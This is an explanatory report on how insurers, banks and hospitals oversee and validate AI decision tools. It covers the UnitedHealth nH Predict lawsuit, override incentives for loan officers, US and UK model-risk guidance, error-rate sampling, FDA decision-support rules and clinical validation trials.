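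SB 1120 is more specific than the AI Act about what the reviewer must know and look at, but it sets no minimum review time, and a reviewer's licence does not guarantee one. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate case against the insurer Cigna, which is contesting it. According to the complaint, a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, licensed doctors made all of those denials. SB 1120's words "review and consider" ought to rule out this practice in California, but to enforce them a regulator would have to prove what a doctor had not read.

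The litigation over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a harder case. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in its database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he needed no more. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

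His estate and other patients' families sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the tool to stop paying for care too early and in bad faith. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians determine medical necessity.

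SB 1120 does not settle the dispute because it came into force after Lokken's care and because he had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the federal insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Federal law overrides most state regulation of these plans, so the court dismissed many of the families' claims in February 2025, as ArentFox Schiff explains in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions, and the families say it broke this promise.

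Even if a physician signed every denial, that physician may have had little freedom to disagree with the prediction. Potter describes internal documents, obtained by the news site STAT, that show a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could have extended one stay and shortened another, so its effect on any single patient is uncertain. But according to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, the complaint also alleges that the company "disciplined and terminated" employees who departed from the prediction, even when a patient needed more care.

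A more famous figure from the lawsuit, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is weaker evidence. The families base it on the roughly 90% of appealed denials that were overturned. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases. Potter also notes that more than 80% of appealed denials were overturned across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The high reversal rate is a reason to distrust such denials in general, but it does not show how often this tool was wrong.

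By late September 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true, and the parties were still gathering evidence. The families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for plans that did not deliver the promised review of claims. UnitedHealth wanted to respond that courts cannot revisit prices filed with a regulator, and a magistrate judge allowed this defence on 1 September. The judge also gave the families until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court had not yet certified the case as a class action, so it could not proceed on behalf of patients in general.

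The most useful evidence may come from an order of 9 March 2026. ArentFox Schiff reports that it requires UnitedHealthcare to hand over performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on these claims. Some records go back to 2017, two years before the tool came into use, so the families can compare how the company rewarded its staff before and after. The records could also show what happened to medical directors who disagreed, while a job description would show only that they were allowed to.

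### A reviewer who loses pay for being slow

The same problem can arise at a bank even if nobody forbids overrides. Suppose a loan officer needs three minutes to check and accept a recommendation but 15 minutes to override one, because an override requires a written justification and a call to a manager. The officer works seven hours a day and loses a bonus if they complete fewer than 126 cases in that time.

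An officer who accepts everything the model recommends can clear 140 cases a day. Three overrides reduce the total to 128, and four reduce it to 124, which is too few to earn the bonus. If the model makes eight mistakes in a day and the officer spots them all, the officer can correct only three without losing the bonus.

This officer has the information and competence to reach a different result, and formally has the authority. By the definition above, oversight is real for about three errors a day and doubtful for the rest. It is less clear what a court would decide. The bank could argue that it meets Article 26 because the officer is trained and authorised, and that a person who reads every file is meaningfully involved under Article 22 or the British test. The EDPS takes a stricter view of agency. In its opinion, reviewers have agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences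 for overriding the system.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices to people whose figures did not match. Employees were responsible for validating the notices and could in theory override them. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under pressure from internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

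Banks have good reasons to measure speed, since applicants want an answer and an officer who takes an hour over every simple case is doing the job badly. But a penalty for slowness does the most harm when one answer takes longer than the other, and here disagreeing with the tool takes five times as long as agreeing. DLA Piper warns that in high-volume work this imbalance can turn a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them, without anyone noticing. The bank could require a short justification for acceptances as well as overrides, or leave the time spent on overrides out of the target. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, but this bank has set a minimum.

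To check whether its target is distorting decisions, a bank can count each officer's overrides by day. The count should vary from day to day with the number of errors the model makes. If officers stop at three on most days, they are probably letting other errors through to protect their bonus.

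## How banks check AI outputs before they reach customers

A loan officer who reads one file at a time cannot tell that letters from version 1.9 of the letter model contain invented reasons more often than letters from version 1.8 did, so banks also have to test the models. Assurance is the testing, checking and monitoring that give grounds for relying on a system's outputs. Banks did this for statistical models long before they had generative AI.

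In 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on risk models that proved badly wrong and that too few people had challenged. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

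The law firm comparison in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) covers most of these changes:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theory and assumptions | Only complex methods, so simple spreadsheets and fixed rules fall outside |
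| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | People independent enough to stay objective |
| Cases where staff overrule the model | Banks should track and analyse them | No discussion |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Excluded |

Neither text is law. The agencies now state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The 2011 text still describes the work more fully, and the stages below mostly follow it.

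### The list of models

A bank first has to know what models it has. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry should list the model's purpose, its inputs and their sources, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation.

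At the bank that refused the car loan, the scoring model and the letter model need separate entries because either can fail while the other works. A single list for the whole bank also reveals shared weaknesses. If the car loan team and the credit card team both score applicants on the same agency's files, one mix-up at the agency can lead both to refuse people wrongly, and neither team would see the connection from its own records.

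The bank then rates each model so it can focus on those that could do the most damage. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The bank weighs this against the model's materiality, meaning how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch its performance.

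The scoring model is material by any measure. The letter model is harder to classify, because the 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A letter that gives a false reason costs the bank almost nothing unless someone complains, but it may stop the applicant from discovering a debt wrongly recorded as hers. A bank that rates models only by the money at stake would rank the letter model near the bottom.

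### Independent validation

In model validation, people independent of the developers test whether a model suits its intended use, normally before the bank first uses it. Under the 2026 text, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation if it tells users about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on the number of cases.

The validator first examines the scoring model's design, asking why one missed phone bill counts so heavily and whether the past borrowers in the training data resemble the people who apply now. The validator also changes one input at a time to see how far the score moves. If living at an address for one month less lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, the model is probably unstable.

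The next check is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. About 50 should default, though the number would usually fall between 36 and 64 by chance. If 80 default, the model has underestimated the risk, and the bank needs to find out why. Borrowers may not default until years into a loan, so the 2011 guidance also recommends early warning measures, such as payments missed in the first few months.

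Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened, so it can't show whether an applicant who was refused a car loan would have repaid it. This is a serious limitation, because a model could turn away thousands of good borrowers and still do well on the ones it accepted.

Benchmarking can reveal some of these mistakes. The validator compares the model's inputs and outputs with those from another source, such as a credit bureau, which the 2011 guidance suggests for credit models. If the validator rescored a batch of refused applicants using a second agency's files, the woman would get 63 instead of 41, because only the first agency had recorded someone else's debt in her file. The gap would not prove which file was right, but it would give the bank a reason to investigate the difference.

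A letter can't be checked against a later outcome, so the validator of the model that drafts the letters has to compare its drafts with the applicants' files. A useful test would be to take several hundred old refusals and check whether the reason given in each draft matches the factor that lowered the applicant's score most.

When a bank buys a model, the provider may refuse to show its code or data. The 2011 guidance tells banks to then rely more on benchmarking and on testing how the output changes when the inputs vary, and to judge the model by its results on their own customers. It also recommends a contingency plan in case the provider stops supporting the product. The 2026 text keeps the principle that a bank should validate the models it buys.

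### Who can make the developers change it

A validator may find a serious fault and be ignored. The agencies' remedy is "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. In 2011 they wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Effective challenge requires that someone outside the lending team can delay a launch. Suppose the validator finds that the scoring software matches debts to applicants by name alone, and fixing this would delay the launch by two months. A validator whose bonus depends on launching on time has a reason to call the fault minor. One who reports to the head of lending may describe it accurately and be overruled.

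Under the 2011 guidance, the evidence that validators have influence is a pattern of cases in which validation changed a model or its use. An examiner can ask to see those cases. If a bank has validated 40 models and changed none, its models may be excellent, but it is more likely that the bank ignores its validators.

The people who use a model also challenge it, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question results that work to their advantage. A lending team will complain if a model turns away profitable customers. But the team loses nothing when a model writes a refusal letter that gives the wrong reason, so those errors will probably go unreported unless someone outside the team looks for them.

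The 2026 text keeps effective challenge but plays down organisational separation, making the quality of validation depend more on the rigour of the review than on the bank's structure. This is reasonable up to a point, since a reviewer in a separate department can still do a poor job, and the 2011 guidance already let developers do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it. But rigour is difficult to judge from outside, while an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether the validator reports to the person who wants the model launched.

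### Approval for a stated use

A bank approves a model for a particular use. It might approve the scoring model for personal loans of up to £15,000 to people living in Britain, and the letter model only for drafting letters that a person will check. If validation finds significant faults, the 2011 guidance advises the bank to withhold approval or allow only tightly limited use until it has fixed them.

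Both American texts warn that a sound model can be risky when people use it for a purpose other than the one it was built for. For example, the collections team might notice that the letter model writes well and start using it for letters about missed payments. The validator tested whether the model's reasons for refusals were true, but nobody has tested whether it states the right arrears or how it writes to someone who has just lost a job. The team should ask for a new approval, and is more likely to do so if the inventory entry plainly describes what the model is for.

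### Which cases go to a person

Once the model is live, the bank has to decide which outputs to review more closely. A referral threshold sends a case to a person, or to someone more senior, when the case crosses a set limit. The simplest threshold is based on loan size. At this bank, any loan above £7,500 needs a second approver under the four-eyes check.

Banks can also refer cases with scores close to the cut-off. If the bank refuses below 50, it might send every score from 45 to 55 to an experienced underwriter, because small errors in the model matter most there. The woman's case would not be referred. The false debt lowered her score from 63, a clear acceptance, to 41, a clear refusal, and both scores are outside that range.

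A better threshold for her case would send an officer any refusal that depends on a single item. Suppose 300 of 1,000 refusals would become acceptances if one debt were removed. If an officer took two minutes to compare the name, birth date and address on that debt with the application, checking all 300 would take ten hours. A full check of all 1,000 files, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours. Most of the 300 debts will be genuine, so the work will be dull, and the check won't help people whose files contain several small errors.

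### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must be able to state why they refused someone credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, however complicated the model is.

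An American bank would therefore break the rule by sending the woman the original draft letter, with its invented reason. The letter would be unlawful even if the debt had been hers and the refusal correct.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. In Britain, the Consumer Credit Act requires lenders to name the agency when its information led to a refusal, but lenders have no general duty to give the principal reasons, as American lenders do.

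Software can do part of this check on every letter. The scoring model records which factors counted most, so the bank can block any letter whose stated reason does not match them. The bank could also insert the reason from a fixed list and have the language model write only the rest of the letter. Neither method would have revealed that the debt belonged to a stranger, because the letter would have matched the score.

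After two pilot projects with language models in consumer finance, the FCA similarly concluded that checking the models' outputs takes both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). A program can reliably compare two reason codes 50,000 times, but a person is better at noticing when a technically accurate letter is likely to mislead.

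### What a clean sample proves

The bank sends 50,000 AI-drafted letters a month, including confirmations, replies to questions and refusals. It cannot afford to have an expert check every letter, so a quality team draws 300 at random and compares each with the customer's file. This month the team finds no errors.

That doesn't mean there are none. If a proportion p of all letters contain an error, the chance that 300 random letters are all clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

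p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If more than 1% of the letters were wrong, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20, so the bank can be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%. But at 50,000 letters a month, a 1% error rate would still mean 500 bad letters. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of letters in a clean sample, so the bank can easily work out how many letters it would need to check to support a lower limit.

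| Letters sampled, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad letters a month this still allows | Reviewing time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 250 hours |

These are upper limits, and the real number of bad letters may be far lower. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error in the letters they read. If they catch only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of 2%, or 1,000 bad letters.

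The bank can check refusals more thoroughly without reading more letters. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 letters are refusals. A random sample of 300 letters will contain only about 30 refusals. Even if all 30 are correct, the error rate among refusals could still be nearly 10%, which is almost 500 bad letters. If the team spent the same 25 hours reading 300 refusals and found no errors, that upper limit would fall to about 50. The team would learn nothing about the other letters that month, but a mistake in a confirmation usually does less harm.

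The bank can stop a bad batch of letters if it holds each day's letters until the team has read that day's sample. If the team samples at the end of the month, customers already have their letters and the bank can only send corrections.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A model can get worse after approval because its customers, the economy or the software changes. The monthly sample will catch some of these declines, but slowly. If letter model 1.9 arrives in the last week of the month, only about 75 of the 300 sampled letters will come from it. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 75, the model's true error rate could still be nearly 4%, so the bank should draw a fresh sample after every update.

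Under the 2011 guidance, banks should also examine why staff override a model's outputs and how the overridden cases turn out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means that the model needs rebuilding.

Overrides are especially useful in lending because they show whether applicants the model rejected go on to repay. If officers overrule 200 refusals and 4% of those borrowers default, compared with 5% of the borrowers the model accepted, the model is evidently refusing some good customers. Its other refusals may still have been right, since the officers chose the cases that looked strongest.

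Orrick notes that the 2026 text drops the discussion of overrides. Banks can still analyse overrides, but those that want to save money now have less reason to do so. A low override rate can also make a poor model look accurate. Where officers lose their bonus at the fourth override of the day, the rate may be low because they want to keep the bonus.

If monitoring finds a serious fault, someone must be able to take the model out of use. The 2011 guidance gave risk-control staff authority to restrict models and advised banks to reject a model whose faults they could not fix. The newer text mentions adjustment, redevelopment and limits on use, but not rejection.

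It helps to set the trigger before anyone has a launch or a budget to defend. The bank might suspend the letter model whenever a monthly sample of 300 contains two or more false reasons. If the true error rate were 1%, this rule would suspend the model in about 80% of months. At a rate of 0.1% it would do so in about 4%, so false alarms would be rare. Managers will be tempted to explain away the second error unless the bank has another way to send its letters, such as fixed templates, and a plan for customers who have already received a false reason.

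### What the new American guidance leaves out

If an American bank with more than $30 billion in assets used the same two models, the new guidance would cover the scoring model, even if it used machine learning. The guidance would not cover the letter model, because a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives as its reason that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators think the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but adds that banks still have to manage the risks. The OCC's footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management and governance. Consumer law also applies, so Regulation B covers a false reason for a credit decision whichever program wrote it.

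The American Banker column accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and that rigid use of it was slowing thoughtful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to guess what answers would satisfy them.

The agencies' reason is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within a year, but a weaker one against general principles. Whatever the technology, a bank can test a model before using it, name an owner and limit its purpose. Independent testing is also most valuable when a model is new.

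Still, the critics may overstate what banks lost. SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative outputs, so it arguably never applied to a model that writes letters. For tools outside its scope, a footnote in the 2011 text called for "a rigorous control process" but did not describe one. The 2026 footnote is vaguer, though both leave banks to design the controls.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses that term for AI, following an executive order. The framework is mainly about generative AI and agents. It bases the intensity of control on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it, and less on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that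 only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). Refusal letters go to customers, so the letter model would probably rank higher under this approach than under one based on the bank's own losses.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank has documented what a system may and may not do, and when a person must review or suspend it. They may also check whether monitoring covers rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Banks can still learn from it what an examiner might ask, which is much of what the critics wanted.

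The framework is only for the OCC's own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. By June, federal examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

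Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, saying they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The request would only gather views, so all three agencies probably won't issue formal guidance soon. They have also proposed new guidance on the risks of outside suppliers, which would matter to banks that buy their AI. In November they extended the comment period for that proposal.

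### The British approach

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations for how banks manage their models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, in practice the larger ones. Its five principles cover identifying and rating models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

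Much of this resembles SR 11-7, but SS1/23 defines a model more broadly. The definition covers models with qualitative output and has no exclusion for generative AI, so a large British bank would struggle to argue that its letter-writing model is exempt just because it produces text. The bank must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, which links validation to that manager's personal duties.

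A smaller lender may fall outside SS1/23, but it must still follow the FCA's rules on how firms treat customers. The FCA has declined to write separate rules for AI. Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms have found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply in new situations.

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew these from its supervision, its contact with firms and its schemes for testing AI. They cover governance and accountability, the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working when something fails. On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on its expectations for AI agents.

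Overreliance on AI providers is one of the FCA's concerns in the October examples, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. This matters for accountability because a bank that repeats a provider's error rate to the regulator is passing on the provider's assurance. For example, the provider of the letter model might tell the bank that only 0.2% of its drafts contain an error, which would mean about 100 bad letters a month if the figure holds for this bank. But the provider may have measured the rate on simpler letters or an older version of the model, or may have counted only errors of grammar and fact, not false reasons.

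The FCA's examples are not new rules, and they don't specify how much checking is enough. A bank could read 300 or 3,000 letters a month and claim to follow good practice either way. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and be ready to show evidence. For the letter model, that evidence would include the bank's own samples, the number of errors in each, and a record of how the bank responded to them.

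## How hospitals check AI outputs before they reach patients

A company usually has to satisfy a regulator or an approved outside body before it can sell AI as a medical device, whereas a bank may buy a model that no regulator has examined. A careful hospital then tests the product on records from its own past patients, runs it on current patients without showing anyone the results, and releases it on one or two wards. Once the tool is in general use, a clinician signs each output and the hospital keeps looking for errors.

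### What a regulator's clearance covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Most AI devices reach the American market through its 510(k) route, which requires the provider to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, and 668 of them took this route.

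The published evidence for those devices was thin. Fewer than half the records gave the size of the test sample, and the median among those was 300. Only 31 gave any demographic characteristics, and only six described a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but a hospital with many patients over 80 often cannot find out whether the provider tested the product on anyone that old.

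Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and found only three that anyone had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Their search could have missed trials that used a different product name, and some devices, such as a program that measures distances on a scan, don't need a trial of this kind.

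Clearance can stop a product that fails at its stated task in the provider's own tests. It is much weaker evidence of how the product will work with one hospital's scanners, records and patients. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers not to treat clearance as sufficient evidence of safety in their own setting.

### When the FDA treats software as a device

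Some clinical software never goes through this process, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding guidance on where the line falls. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version that was three weeks old, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. Software is outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

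1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

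The tool that drafted the pneumonia patient's discharge summary probably meets the first three criteria, since the FDA lists summaries such as discharge papers among its examples. The criterion of independent review is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that the software provider identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and point out any missing or unexpected data for the patient.

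In one of its examples, the FDA classifies a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a medical device because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record the program used, which factors mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. The classification applies even though the developers trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the doctor has plenty of time to think.

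A ward doctor can check the facts in a language model's draft if the software shows where they came from, even though the doctor can't inspect how the model chose its words. If the software had shown that the blood thinner came from the admission-day drug chart, the doctor would have had a reason to look at a later chart.

The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary test results. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA previously dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and that moving it has not changed the agency's overall approach. The FDA has still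 not explained when a decision becomes "time-critical".

The law firm Hooper Lundy describes a larger change. Software outside the device definition could previously offer only a list of treatment options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Small differences in a product can move it across the line:

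| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the product as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment |
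| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings, to guide immediate action |

The FDA's test depends on what the provider intends the software to enable, not on how busy the doctor is. A doctor with forty discharge summaries to sign before the end of a shift may have no more time to review each one than to review a sepsis alert, even though the summaries are less urgent. The software would still be outside the device rules.

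The hospital could also undermine the exemption by changing how it uses the tool. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations directly to patients as a device. If a product sent drafts to patients at midnight unless a doctor objected, its provider would struggle to argue that it was exempt.

### The clinical safety officer

England also requires safety checks on health IT systems, whether or not they are medical devices. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains the two standards involved. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, family practices and other care organisations that use the systems. Each organisation must assess how its system could harm patients, keep the results on file, and appoint a registered clinician trained in risk management as the Clinical Safety Officer responsible for this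 work.

Much of it goes into a hazard log. For the drafting tool, one entry might read as follows:

- **Hazard:** the draft lists a medicine that the ward has stopped.
- **Possible harm:** the family doctor renews the prescription and the patient bleeds to death.
- **Cause:** the model reads the drug chart from the day of admission.
- **Controls:** the software highlights every difference between the first and latest charts, and a pharmacist confirms the list.

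The hospital's safety officer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "The doctor will check" is a weak control if it is the only one listed for a hazard, particularly when the log lists it for thirty others too. The log can also include only hazards that someone has thought of. If the provider's safety officer knows that the model reads old charts but doesn't tell the hospital's officer, the hospital's officer may never log that hazard.

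According to the NHS's guidance for developers, a provider that has managed risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, still has to meet DCB0129. The legal force of the standards is less clear. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, but the review document describes a weaker duty to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards. That duty took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 it has been possible to extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

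*Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* records that NHS England consulted on revising the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Before that, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and all found important gaps, including in AI governance. They also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for non-compliance. A Clinical Safety Officer is easy to identify but, unlike a bank's senior manager, may never have to explain a poor hazard log to a regulator.

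American hospitals have no equivalent national standard. The closest is voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The Joint Commission accredits most of the country's hospitals, but they don't have to follow the guidance to remain accredited.

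The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. URAC, another American accreditor, launched a health care AI accreditation in 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users. Schemes like these are useful for confirming that a hospital has a committee, a policy and a monitoring plan, but a hospital with all three could still send out a summary with the wrong medicines.

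### Testing on the hospital's own patients

In local validation, a hospital runs the tool on records of its past patients and compares the outputs with what happened. The best-known example is a test of a sepsis model that Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, provided to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis.

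At the alert threshold examined, Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one. Epic had reported much better accuracy from its own tests, so a hospital that trusted those figures would have had no reason to expect so many missed cases. Epic later reworked the model.

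The hospital with the drafting tool could do something similar by generating summaries for several hundred past patients and having a pharmacist compare each list of medicines with the full record. The sample should include plenty of patients whose doctors stopped a drug during the stay, because otherwise it may be full of simple cases in which the first and last charts are the same.

Past records are also more complete and accurate than live ones, because by the time a hospital uses a stay for testing, staff have entered late results, corrected mistakes and filled in missing notes. On the morning of discharge, a doctor may not yet have written the note explaining why the ward stopped the blood thinner. Local validation would give the model information it won't have in real use, so its results can look better than they should.

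### A silent trial in Toronto

A silent trial runs the AI system on live cases while hiding its outputs from the people who make the decisions. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a textbook chapter, lists what a hospital can learn from one, including how many alerts the tool produces in real operations, how many are false given how staff actually fill in records, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients.

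In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) reported such a trial of a model they had developed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

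The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in the original tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. Clinicians could not see the model's scores, so the scores did not affect any infant's care. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

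A format change is easy to overlook because the image may look normal to a clinician. The provider's accuracy figures would not have revealed it, since they were correct for the old images. No doctors used the repaired model during the trial, so the trial could not show whether it would improve their decisions. A silent trial of the drafting tool has the same limitation. If hidden drafts list a stopped medicine in 6 of 200 cases, the hospital knows that the tool makes this error about 3% of the time, but not how many of the six errors a doctor would correct.

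Hiding the outputs can also be uncomfortable. Suppose a silent model for detecting deterioration gives an extremely high score to a patient the ward team considers well. If a researcher warns the team, that case no longer shows what would have happened without the model. If nobody warns them and the patient dies, the family may ask why the hospital ignored a correct warning. The hospital can reasonably answer that it had no grounds yet to trust the score. Even so, it should decide before the trial begins whether anyone will see extreme results and what that person may do about them.

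### One ward first

In a limited release, clinicians use the tool on real patients, but in only one or two places. The hospital can then see for the first time how people work with the tool, and some faults become visible only at this stage.

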